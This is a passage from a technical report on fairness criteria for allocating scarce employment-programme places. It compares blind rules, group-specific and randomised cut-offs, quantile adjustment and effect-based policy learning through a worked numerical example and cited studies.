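The selection formula for blind rules gives the same cut-offs when the agency knows each person's sex. P(women | x) is then 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so Δ is 2 for women and −2 for men. With t = 0.575 and k = 0.0375, the cut-offs are t + 2k = 0.65 and t − 2k = 0.50. Here k, which measures what the agency gives up for equality, is less than half its value of 1/12 under the blind rule. Permitting some inequality therefore gains the agency only one more case for every 13 percentage points of gap, instead of one for every 6 under the blind rule.

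Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that equal opportunity also needs only one cut-off per group. Lowering a group's cut-off reaches a larger share of its cases, so the agency can lower the men's cut-off and raise the women's until the two shares match. In the example, places go to all type A women and about 5 type B women, and to all type A and type B men and about 15 type C men. This reaches 60 per cent of the expected cases in each sex, compared with 57 per cent under the best blind rule.

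### Randomised cut-offs for equalised odds

Equalised odds also requires equal selection rates among people who would have found work in time. One cut-off per group can rarely equalise both rates, because moving the women's cut-off changes both of their rates at once. Each possible cut-off gives the women one pair of rates. These pairs form the women's ROC curve, and the men have their own. Single cut-offs satisfy equalised odds only where the two curves meet, and the cut-offs there may select far more or far fewer people than the agency has places for.

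Hardt and colleagues solve this by leaving some decisions to chance. They give a group two cut-offs. Everyone above the upper one gets a place, nobody below the lower one does, and each person in between gets a place with a fixed probability. The agency can then reach pairs of rates below the group's curve as well as on it, and it picks the best pair that every group can reach. This pair always lies on the lowest curve, so the lottery makes selection in the other groups less accurate until it matches the group that the model predicts least well.

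With 90 places, the men's curve is the lower one in the example. Men get places strictly in order of risk, so everyone of types A and B gets one, as do about 14 of type C. All 40 type A women also get a place, and the agency allocates the remaining six or so by lottery among the other women. One solution gives women of types B and C a 12 per cent chance and women of type D a 7 per cent chance. In both sexes, the rule then selects 59 per cent of those who would become long-term unemployed and 32 per cent of everyone else. It reaches 57.7 expected cases, one fewer than equal opportunity, because about two type D women, with a risk of only 0.20, get places that type B women could have had.

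The cost can be much higher. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They imagined a lender that makes money on people with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone would earn it 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit. Separate cut-offs for each race, set so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, would earn 92.8 per cent. Equalised odds would earn 80.2 per cent and statistical parity 69.8 per cent.

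They see an advantage in this cost, because the lender bears it and can reduce it by making better predictions for all groups. That reasoning applies only partly to an employment service with a fixed budget. The service also has a reason to improve its predictions, but until it does, the job seekers it fails to reach are the ones who lose out.

Hardt and colleagues advise collecting better data before making any adjustment, and they do not treat equal error rates as proof of fairness. They constructed two situations with identical statistics. In one, the score relies on group membership, and in the other it relies on something like income, which directly affects whether people repay. No test based only on scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish the two. Their procedure has nevertheless become a standard tool, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still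 uses it as a benchmark.

### Replacing scores by ranks

An agency has to recalculate separate cut-offs whenever its budget changes. It can avoid this with quantile adjustment, which applies to the risk score the same rank method that Bearth and colleagues applied to features:

adjusted score = G⁻¹(F_s(r)).

Here F_s(r) is the share of group s with a score of r or lower, and G⁻¹(u) is the score at rank u in a distribution common to all groups.

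If scores vary continuously, the adjusted score is independent of the group. F_s(R) is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so it is independent of S. Applying G⁻¹ keeps it independent because G⁻¹ is the same function for everyone.

Tied scores need one more step. Following earlier work, Bearth and colleagues give each tied person a random rank within the range that the tied people occupy. Type B women, for example, occupy ranks 0.40 to 0.60 among women. Because there is a single score rather than many separately adjusted features, no combinations are left that could reveal a person's group. This holds only if programme assignment depends on the score alone. If caseworkers also consider education or region, differences between groups can return.

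There are two usual choices for the common distribution. The first is the pooled distribution, which contains the scores of all women and men together. The second is the average of the group quantiles,

G⁻¹(u) = Σₛ pₛFₛ⁻¹(u),

where pₛ is the share of group s in the population. This is the average of the women's and the men's scores at rank u, weighted by the size of each group. In the example, a woman at the 80th percentile of women has a score of 0.70 and a man at the 80th percentile of men has 0.65. The pooled distribution has 0.70 at that rank, so the man moves up and the woman stays where she is. With the average, both get 0.675.

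Both versions keep the within-group order, so they select the same people for any fixed number of places. With 90 places, both select the 45 women and 45 men in the table. The choice between them matters when the agency uses the scores for something else. According to a theorem that Divol and Gaucher cite from earlier research, the average changes the original scores as little as possible in squared error. In the example, its mean squared change is 0.00225, compared with 0.00375 for the pooled version.

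The pooled version leaves the overall distribution of scores unchanged, so a cut-off the agency fixed in advance still selects the same number of people. In the example, 90 people have an original score of at least 0.65. That number is still 90 after the pooled adjustment, but falls to 60 after averaging. The pooled version would therefore suit an agency that has promised support to everyone above a certain score better. The adjusted score is no longer a probability under either version. For example, the pooled version raises 15 type C men to 0.65, although their risk remains 0.50.

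### The cost in public programmes

The most direct evidence on how group-specific selection affects accuracy when places are limited comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020). Their paper, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this in four settings. Three came from their own projects with public authorities, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for American teachers.

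| Setting | Places | Predicted outcome | How common | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Booked into jail within a year | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 properties | Safety violation within a year | 43% | Income of the neighbourhood |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Not back at school next year | 25% | Over-age for their grade or not |
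| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 projects | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | Poverty level of the school |

They aimed for equal opportunity. In a cohort with known outcomes, they ranked each group by score and calculated for each person what share of the group's actual cases ranked at least as high. They then merged the groups in order of these shares and took people from the top until all places were filled, which showed how many places each group should get. To imitate real use, they applied these allocations to the next cohort, whose outcomes had not been used to fit the models. They repeated this for five to ten cohorts in each setting.

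Before adjustment, the lists in Kansas reached a share of cases among white people about 50 per cent larger than the share among non-white people. The largest disparity, in El Salvador, was 250 per cent. The adjustment substantially reduced the disparities in all four settings and changed precision by no more than one percentage point, or at most five fewer correct selections on a list of 500 people. None of the differences in precision was statistically significant (p-values between 0.47 and 0.84). With so few cohorts, these tests could have missed a small loss, but the estimates make a large one unlikely.

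In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that the fairness adjustment had almost no effect on precision at any length. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 per cent of each cohort, fluctuated more than those for black people. Choosing a different model for each group did not improve precision and left larger disparities for small groups. They also tested a method that imposes equality during training, but a list of its 500 highest scores was no more equal than an unadjusted one, because the method had not been designed for a fixed number of places.

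Precision falls more in the example with 200 people, from 68 to 65 per cent. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two conditions that would explain the difference. The first is that places are scarce. The cut-offs are then so high that people just below them are nearly as likely to be cases as people just above, so exchanging one for another barely lowers precision. In the example, 45 per cent of the population gets a place and the men's cut-off reaches down to type C. The second is that the model predicts about equally well for all groups.

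In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) proved that when this second condition fails, the loss from requiring equal opportunity has no upper limit. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 future cases, and there are 100 places. The model identifies every case in the first group but gives everyone in the second a risk of 0.10. Ranking by risk reaches 100 cases, all in the first group. Equal opportunity requires reaching the same share of cases in both groups, but places in the second can only be assigned at random. About 91 of the 100 places therefore go to the second group, and the agency reaches only 18 cases. Statistical parity, with 50 places for each group, would reach 55.

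Bachmat and Livni Navon propose counting only the cases in each group that the agency could have reached if it had given all its places to that group. In this example, that is 100 cases in the first group and 10 in the second, so the agency splits its places equally and reaches 55 cases. They proved a limit on how many cases an agency can lose by using this version. Their results do not contradict the four experiments, but they mean that an agency should check how well its model predicts for each group before it assumes that equal opportunity will lose few cases.

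Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, propose a single cut-off for all groups. They accept that group-specific cut-offs offer better trade-offs, but rule them out because American law forbids them in fields such as hiring and credit. Their method chooses the cut-off by weighing missed cases, wasted places and the gap between groups, without exceeding the agency's capacity. In more than 80 per cent of the configurations they tested, capacity alone determined the cut-off. Once a single cut-off on unadjusted scores fills every place, the agency can only raise it, which leaves places empty.

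When the number of places isn't fixed, separate cut-offs can also make groups equal by making one worse off. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that putting more weight on equality between groups can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. If the aim is instead to help the worst-off group, no group's acceptance rate falls. Lipton and colleagues similarly allow a rule that nobody in the disadvantaged group may lose a place they would otherwise have had. When an agency's places are all taken, someone has to lose out, because each extra man takes a place from a woman.

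### Objections to deciding by group

An agency cannot apply a group-aware rule to attributes it does not record, such as religion or family origin. Asking for them would create a sensitive record and give people a reason to answer falsely. Attributes that the agency does know can also change. A foreigner who becomes a citizen would immediately switch to the citizens' cut-off, even though their job prospects had not changed.

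A more fundamental objection is that using the protected attribute treats people with the same record differently, which blind rules avoid. In the example, every type B man gets a place, but only one in four type B women does.

Defenders can reply that the blind rule is also unfair to some people. It gives places to people with a risk of 0.50 ahead of 25 people of type A, who have the highest risk of all. Under separate cut-offs, nobody loses a place to a lower-risk person of their own sex, although 15 type B women lose theirs to lower-risk men. Each rule is fair under a different comparison between people, and accuracy alone is not enough to settle which comparison matters more. The objection is also weaker where sex affects the risk directly, since two people with the same record may then have different risks. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of separate cut-offs may correct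 for past discrimination while others may themselves be discriminatory.

Another objection to the randomised procedure concerns people within the same group. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied the procedure to the credit data that Hardt and colleagues had used. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50 per cent chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. The odds also differed by race. Black applicants between their two cut-offs had a 97.2 per cent chance, which no white applicant had at any score, and no black applicant had a 50 per cent chance. Small and colleagues call this a violation of "individual odds".

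They propose replacing the fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 at the lower cut-off to 1 at the upper one. Higher scores then always bring better odds, a small difference in score cannot cause a sudden jump in the odds, and every group has access to the same range of odds. Depending on the curve, the applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. Accuracy on the credit data changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and equalised odds still held almost exactly. On data about reoffending, with four groups defined by race and sex, accuracy changed by less than 0.03 percentage points.

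The same idea helps a little in the example. The agency could still satisfy equalised odds by giving women of type B a 13 per cent chance, type C 10 per cent and type D 7 per cent, instead of giving types B and C the same 12 per cent. Chance would still decide between women with identical records, and the curve for women would still differ from the rule for men. An agency that objects to lotteries can choose equal opportunity instead, which needs lotteries only to break ties.

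## The case for leaving scores alone and judging the results

Blind and group-aware adjustments both change who gets a place so that the assignments meet a statistical condition. Some researchers reject this approach. They would make the risk score as accurate as possible, leave it unadjusted, and judge fairness by how the policy that uses it affects people.

### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from costs and benefits. Let v(1) be the net benefit of helping someone who would have the bad outcome, and v(0) the net benefit, usually negative, of helping someone who would not. For a person with risk r, the expected benefit is r × v(1) + (1 − r) × v(0), which is positive when

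r > v(0) / (v(0) − v(1)).

The main example is screening for diabetes. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as a blood test costs, doctors should test everyone whose risk is above 2 per cent. Race is not part of this rule, though it may help to estimate a patient's risk.

In a survey of about 15,000 American adults, 11 per cent of Asian and 9 per cent of white people had diabetes. Doctors using a risk cut-off of 1.5 per cent would test 81 per cent of Asian and 69 per cent of white people. To achieve statistical parity by testing 75 per cent of each group, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2 per cent for Asian people and lower it to 1 per cent for white people. This would harm some Asian people, who would miss a test they need, and some white people, who would have a test they are better off without.

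The single cut-off also produces unequal error rates. Among people without diabetes, doctors would test 79 per cent of Asian and 67 per cent of white people. The score is not less accurate for Asian people. More of them simply have risks above the cut-off, and most people above a cut-off of 1.5 per cent do not have the disease. In general, a group's false positive rate is

E[(1 − r) × 1{r > c}] / E[1 − r],

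where c is the cut-off, 1{r > c} is 1 for people above it and 0 for everyone else, and the averages run over the group. This rate depends on how risks are spread across the whole group, so two groups with different spreads will almost always have different rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single cut-off violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates.

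Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether an agency holds two groups to the same standard depends on the people at the margin, or cut-off, but error rates also count everyone far above or below it. In the example with 200 people, an agency that ranks everyone by risk selects 40 per cent of the women who would have found work in time and 19 per cent of the men who would have. But the lowest-risk women and men it selects are all type B, with a risk of 65 per cent.

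The argument depends on estimating risks well, which can mean using the protected attribute. Asian people have diabetes more often than white people of the same age and body mass index, so a score that leaves out race underestimates their risk. At a cut-off of 1.5 per cent on that score, the actual risk is 3 per cent for Asian people and 1 per cent for white people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from leaving out race may be small, and that the legal, political and social advantages of doing so can outweigh the loss.

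Unlike diabetes tests, programme places are limited, so giving one person a place can deny it to another, and people can reasonably disagree about who should get them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied a similar problem, that of a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. They proved that several common fairness criteria would almost always lead the college to admit a class that was both less prepared and less diverse than another it could have admitted. They concluded that the college should weigh the two goals openly.

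### From error rates to consequences

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that an algorithm by itself can be fair or unfair. He writes that its statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". In one of his examples, judges in Kentucky began to use risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Comparing the scores' error rates would not have revealed this.

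Equal error rates can also distract from whether a system works or should exist. Companies that sell automated job interviews advertise that their products have passed bias audits. Narayanan knows of no independent audit of whether these products predict job performance, and journalists found that adding a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video greatly raised the score from one of them. A tool that scored people at random would pass a test for equal selection rates. Narayanan would still use fairness measures as warning signs, but not as constraints.

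He recommends that agencies ask how much an intervention would help each person. Two students may be equally likely to drop out of college, one because of poor grades and the other to run a start-up that already has investors. Counselling would help the first far more. The cut-off formula leaves out this difference because it assumes that everyone who would have the bad outcome gains equally from help, which is clearly untrue of employment programmes.

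### Choosing programmes by their effects

The alternative is to predict how each person would fare under each programme. Statisticians call the outcomes Y(d) a person's potential outcomes. Here Y(d) is 1 if the person would find work within a year under programme d, and 0 otherwise. Only the outcome for the programme they actually attend ever becomes visible. Let μ(d, x) = E[Y(d) | X = x] be the chance of finding work under programme d for people with record x. The risk score is then 1 − μ(0, x), and the expected programme effect is μ(d, x) − μ(0, x). The policy value of a rule π becomes

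V(π) = E[Y(π(X))] = E[μ(π(X), X)].

The agency looks for the rule with the highest V(π) among those that stay within the number of places.

Suppose that the agency in the example now has 50 places in vocational training and 40 in job coaching, with these chances of finding work:

| Type | Risk without a programme | No programme | Training | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
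| B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When a type A and a type C person compete for the last training place, the type A person has the higher risk. But training would raise the type A person's chance of finding work by only 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for the type C person.

A ranking by risk gives the 90 places to types A and B, but it does not determine who gets which programme. If the agency trained type A and coached type B, only 4.5 more people would find work than without any programme. If it trained all of type B, coached 40 people of type A and trained the other ten, 10.5 more would. Under the rule with the highest policy value, the agency would train all of type C and coach 40 people of type A, and 14 more people would find work.

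### Equal places or equal outcomes

Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, define action fairness more strictly than Bearth and colleagues do, because they also require that the rule does not read the protected attribute S. For value fairness, they compare the average outcomes of the groups,

V_s(π) = E[Y(π(X)) | S = s].

One version limits the difference between any two groups' averages to a chosen amount. The other makes the lowest group average as high as possible.

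The table compares five group-blind policies. The agency draws lots when it has too few places for everyone of a type.

| Policy | Training | Coaching | Women who find work | Men who find work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | – | – | 48 | 54 | 102 |
| Highest risk first | 40 B, 10 A | 40 A | 54.6 | 57.9 | 112.5 |
| Highest policy value | 50 C | 40 A | 53.2 | 62.8 | 116 |
| Action fair | 40 B, 5 A, 5 C | 20 A, 20 C | 53.2 | 59.05 | 112.25 |
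| Best for the worst-off group | 40 B, 10 C | 40 A | 54.6 | 59.4 | 114 |

The action-fair policy in the table has the highest value of any policy that gives women and men equal shares of both programmes. Both sexes do worse under it than under the policy that is best for the worst-off group, because equalising the shares means the agency has to coach 20 type C people, who gain half as much from coaching as type A people. The policy with the highest value overall helps the most people, but it widens the gap between women and men from 6 to 9.6 because type C people, who gain the most from training, are mostly men.

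Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show that the usual fairness criteria equalise welfare between groups under particular assumptions about who benefits. Statistical parity does so if every place is worth the same to whoever gets it. Equal opportunity does so if a place is worth something only to people with the relevant outcome, and each group's welfare is scaled so that its maximum is 1. If these assumptions are wrong, a constraint meant to help the disadvantaged group can leave it worse off. In their model of a profit-maximising bank, the constraint does help as long as the same group is disadvantaged under both the assumed and the real benefits.

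Reaching equal outcomes often means giving some people more help than others. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) adds each person's starting position to what they receive and compares the totals. It is meant for programmes like the one run by the Indian charity ARMMAN, which can phone only some of the new mothers enrolled in its health service. ARMMAN gives priority to mothers who use the service least, so that use evens out across demographic groups. Boehmer and Kreisel found that if an agency has to hand out everything, there may be no allocation that meets their most direct criterion. This report's example has a similar limit, since no blind rule can bring the gap between women and men below 3.3.

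### Building fairness into the objective

An agency can pursue value fairness by raising the average outcome of the worst-off group, in this example women. It starts from the policy with the highest value and moves 40 training places from type C to type B. As a result, 1.4 more women and 3.4 fewer men find work. The criterion matters only because places are limited and the rule cannot use the protected attribute. Frauen and colleagues proved that if a rule may use that attribute and nothing else restricts it, some rule with the highest policy value also does best for the worst-off group, because the agency can choose the best assignment for each group separately.

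Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, warn against minimising the gap between groups without also considering how well each group does. In the example, ranking by risk gives the smallest possible gap, 3.3, but so would giving type B no training and leaving 40 places empty, since type B contains as many women as men. Viviano and Bradic therefore first rule out every assignment that the agency could improve for one group without harming another. From the remaining assignments, called the Pareto frontier, they choose the fairest by whatever measure the agency prefers.

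For two groups, they find the frontier by maximising

αW₁(π) + (1 − α)W₀(π)

for every weight α between 0 and 1, where W₁ and W₀ are the average gains of the two groups. Maximising policy value amounts to setting α to the first group's share of the population, so a small minority counts for little. Viviano and Bradic leave α open and let the choice of the fairest assignment determine it.

In the example, ranking by risk is not on the frontier, because moving ten training places from type A to type C would raise the expected number of men who find work by 1.5 without changing the expected number of women who do. The resulting policy is the best one for the worst-off group. Its gap of 4.8 is the smallest on the frontier, though ranking by risk has a smaller gap.

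Viviano and Bradic tested the method on 335 finalists for an entrepreneurship programme for North American students, of whom 26 per cent were women. The programme could take at most 150 and aimed to have participants working in their start-up afterwards. Using one set of applicant characteristics, the rule that maximised the overall average gave an expected share working in their start-up of 37.6 per cent for women and 27.2 per cent for men. Barring the rule from using sex and requiring women to gain at least as much as men on average lowered both shares, to 33.1 and 26.5 per cent. They also considered the rules under which neither sex could do better without the other doing worse. Of these, the one with the smallest difference in selection rates raised the women's share to 43.3 per cent but still cut the men's sharply, to 20.8 per cent. These estimates are rough because there were so few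 applicants.

Another option is to give more weight to people with poor prospects, whatever their group. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, worry that choosing programmes by their effects can favour people who are already better off, as it does with type C. They replace the sum of predicted outcomes μ with the sum of

μ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε),

or of log μ if ε = 1. A small improvement for someone with predicted outcome μ then has weight μ^(−ε). With ε = 0, everyone's gains count equally. As ε grows, the agency gives more and more priority to the people with the worst prospects.

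In the example, the policy with the highest value remains the best choice until ε reaches about 0.83. Above that, type B's gain from training counts for more than type C's, and the best policy is the one that does most for the worst-off group, even though the formula doesn't use sex. Above about 2.3, the last ten training places go to type A, which produces the same assignment as ranking people by risk and giving them the programme that suits them. On this view, an agency that puts the people at highest risk first shows a very strong aversion to inequality.

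Körtner and Bach applied their method to Swiss job seekers who each had five options. It shifted gains towards people with worse prospects but moderately reduced the average gain. They expect larger reductions where programmes mostly help people who already have good prospects.

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2021), in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, base the weights on a person's rank in the distribution of outcomes after the programme. According to *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025), one family of such weights is

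ω(t) = (k − 1)(1 − t)^(k−2),

where t is the rank, from 0 for the lowest outcome to 1 for the highest. With k = 2, everyone has the same weight. With k = 3, the weight is 2(1 − t), so an extra euro of income for someone at the 10th percentile counts nine times as much as for someone at the 90th. Kitagawa and Tetenov, who applied their method to data from an American job-training experiment, intend it for cases where the government cannot redistribute incomes afterwards. If it could, it might do better to maximise total income first and share it out later.

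### Estimating effects from past assignments

All of these objectives depend on estimates of μ(d, x), which are harder to obtain than risk scores. Suppose an agency has records of 1,000 similar people, of whom 100 had training, and about half of each group found work. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points for the risk without training, but 5.3 points for the effect of training, because the effect also depends on the small trained group. Many real effects are smaller. For instance, the Swiss programmes that raised long-term unemployment raised it by only 2 to 3 points on average.

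*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares allocating help by risk with allocating it by estimated effect. Ranking by risk tended to do better than a lottery. Agencies still rely on risk partly because effects are hard to estimate, but simulations with more accurate effect estimates showed large potential gains from using them.

But an agency may not need precise estimates of the effects for everyone, because it only has to get the assignments right. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Casacuberta and Hardt showing that getting assignments right can take less data than estimating how effects differ between people. Bearth and colleagues also cite some evidence from employment services. In an early Swiss study by Lechner and Smith, statistical rules had the potential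 to outperform caseworkers. In Belgian research by Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, assignments based on a few yes-or-no questions led to better outcomes than both caseworkers and random allocation.

Estimating effects from past records requires three assumptions, which Frauen and colleagues state formally:

- The recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the programme the person attended.
- People with any given record had some chance of getting each option.
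- Among people with the same record, past assignment was unrelated to their potential outcomes.

Under these assumptions, an agency can estimate policy value by predicting outcomes for each option or by reweighting past participants. If people with a certain record had a 20 per cent chance of training, each one who was trained counts five times when the agency evaluates a rule that would train all of them. A "doubly robust" estimate combines the two methods and remains valid in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the estimated assignment chances are right.

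Neither method solves the problem of missing information. Suppose training does nothing for people of type C, but caseworkers chose the more motivated half of them for it. If 60 per cent of this half and 40 per cent of the others would have found work anyway, training would appear to raise employment by 20 percentage points. This concern is realistic because Flemish counsellors seemed to know things about job prospects that the score did not capture. Random assignment avoids the problem, and recording more of what caseworkers know reduces it.

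Auditing such a policy for fairness is also difficult. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) is about comparing how often "responders", people who would find work only with training, get a place in each group. No record can identify them. If 50 per cent of a group find work without training and 60 per cent with it, training may have helped 10 per cent and harmed nobody, or helped 30 per cent and harmed 20 per cent. Kallus and Zhou show that, if training never harms anyone, the share of responders with a place can be calculated as the group's total gain from the places it received, divided by what it would gain if everyone in it were trained. That assumption is doubtful for employment services, because some Swiss programmes did more harm than good on average. Kallus and Zhou therefore derive upper and lower bounds for cases where training harms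 some people.

### Benefit, need and the number of places

Even with perfect estimates, maximising benefit can leave out people in great need. Under the policy with the highest value, all 40 people of type B go without a programme despite a risk of 65 per cent, while everyone of type C, with a risk of 50 per cent, gets training. Supporters of effect-based assignment can answer that the agency should choose a higher ε. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* gives them some support, because in its simulations choosing by effect led to better results even when policymakers cared more about high-risk people and the estimates were biased by missing information. Ranking by risk was better only if policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. But the comparison measured success by outcomes alone, so it cannot show whether people in need have a claim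 to support that does not depend on how much it helps them.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that an agency can do far more good by expanding a small programme than by perfecting how it selects people. In the example, an agency that ranks by risk could match the highest-value policy by opening 18 more training places, because the next people on its list are of type C. Whether this is the better investment depends on what the places cost compared with the data and research needed to estimate effects.

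Someone also has to choose ε, α or k, and Narayanan doubts that officials can do this in the abstract. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by comparing specific policies, and that a ranking of values agreed in advance will not hold from one decision to the next. Narayanan suggests that agencies may have to settle their goals while they build and evaluate a model, when they can see the effects of each choice. For example, an employment service could calculate how many women and men would find work under several values of ε before choosing one.

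## Whether a group-blind adjustment really excludes the attribute

Critics of group-blind adjustment think it reintroduces the protected attribute indirectly, because it changes people's scores according to how typical their records are of women or of men. Supporters answer that a person's own sex still makes no difference to the decision. Both descriptions fit the example with 200 people and 90 places. Type D is not in the table because it never gets a place.

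| People | Risk | Ranking by risk | Separate cut-offs | Best blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 type A women | 0.70 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 type A men | 0.70 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 type B women | 0.65 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 type B men | 0.65 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 type C women | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 type C men | 0.50 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Expected cases reached, women | | 41 | 31.25 | 29.5 |
| Expected cases reached, men | | 20 | 27.5 | 26.5 |

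Each adjustment selects 45 women and 45 men, but the group-blind one reaches fewer expected cases in each sex.

The blind rule does not use a person's own sex, but its decisions depend on the sex of the people with the same record. Five type A men lose their places under the rule because 80 per cent of the people with their record are women, even though the adjustment is meant to give men more places. If the record had been equally common in both sexes, the selection formula would have left their score at 0.70.

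### Experiments with hiring and admissions

Lipton and colleagues showed the same effect in a hiring simulation. They generated 2,000 applicants, about half of them women, and made past hiring depend only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance of having been hired. They also gave each applicant a hair length, which was longer on average for women and did not affect past hiring.

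They then trained a blind method by Zafar and colleagues on 70 per cent of the applicants and tested it on the rest. The method uses sex during training to reduce the correlation between sex and the predictions, but does not need it afterwards. It favoured long hair, which brought women's hiring rate to about 105 per cent of men's. The adjustment rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience who would otherwise have been hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

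Lipton and colleagues concede that no real employer would knowingly use hair length. They therefore repeated the test with about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Staff had approved men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other features, such as country of origin and field of interest, revealed little about sex. A model trained to distinguish women from men could tell which was which in a random pair 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

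Even this weak signal affected who got in. The blind method changed decisions mostly for applicants near the cut-off, rejecting those whose records looked male and accepting those whose records looked female. Of the 43 people it newly rejected, 5 were women, and many of those it newly accepted were men.

Before the adjustment, the women's acceptance rate was 71.4 per cent of the men's. The blind method could raise this to 77.6 per cent at most. Separate cut-offs for women and men raised it to 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100 per cent with a loss of less than 1 per cent of accuracy.

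They also compared the methods on five public datasets. The last three columns of the table give the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 means equal rates. The cut-offs in the last column are as accurate as the blind method.

| Prediction | People | Protected attribute | Unadjusted | Blind method | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 32,561 | Sex | 31 | 29 | 53 |
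| Response to marketing | 45,211 | Marital status | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | Sex | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee leaves | 1,470 | Marital status | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer leaves | 7,043 | Marital status | 49 | 84 | 100 |

The blind method did as well as separate cut-offs only on the marketing data. On the credit data it left the rates slightly less equal than before, and accuracy fell from 82 to 74 per cent. Part of this shortfall is due to the algorithm rather than to blindness itself, because the algorithm relies on an approximation and does not find the best blind rule. A newer one such as LinearPost might do better. The experiments do not show whether a better algorithm could avoid rejecting well-qualified women with typically male records.

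### Why a blind score cannot keep everyone in order

Divol and Gaucher proved that, whatever algorithm an agency uses, it can close the gap between women and men only by changing the chances of people whose records contain information about their sex. The best blind score therefore depends on the group estimate Δ as well as on risk, which Divol and Gaucher describe as "indirectly implementing disparate treatment". A feature that has no bearing on a person's risk can still raise or lower their score because it helps to predict sex.

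They also proved that a blind score cannot satisfy statistical parity and still give the higher score to the higher-risk person in every pair of women and every pair of men. This holds whenever the unadjusted scores violate parity and every record occurs in both sexes. The proof assumes that such a score exists and derives a contradiction:

1. The score keeps the order among women, so a woman at the 80th percentile of women by risk is also at the 80th percentile of women by adjusted score. The same is true of men.
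2. Under parity, adjusted scores have the same distribution in both sexes, so any given score marks the same percentile among women as among men.
3. Each record occurs in both sexes and has a single adjusted score. By step 2, it stands at the same percentile in both.
4. The record also has a single risk. By step 1, this must be the risk at that percentile among women and also among men.
5. Since this applies to every record, women and men had the same distribution of risks from the start, and the unadjusted scores already satisfied parity.

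In the example, the blind score is 0.65 for type B and 0.60 for type A, although type A has the higher risk. Better data would not prevent such reversals, because the proof applies to every blind score and already assumes that the agency knows all risks exactly.

If an agency with a fixed number of places starts from a ranking by risk, anyone who loses a place through the adjustment has at least as high a risk as anyone who gains one. Because every record occurs in both sexes, some women lose places while women at lower risk gain them, and the same happens among men. Divol and Gaucher call this envy within a group, and separate cut-offs for women and men avoid it.

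By using a lottery, the agency can ensure that nobody has a worse chance of a place than a person at lower risk, although the lower-risk person may still get a place when the other does not. The theorem rules out scores that always place the higher-risk person strictly above the other, but it allows ties. For example, the agency could give everyone of types A, B and C the same 64 per cent chance of a place. This selects 45 women and 45 men and reaches 55.3 expected cases, only 0.7 fewer than the best blind rule. The drawback is that the lottery determines the result for 140 people, compared with 100 under the best blind rule.

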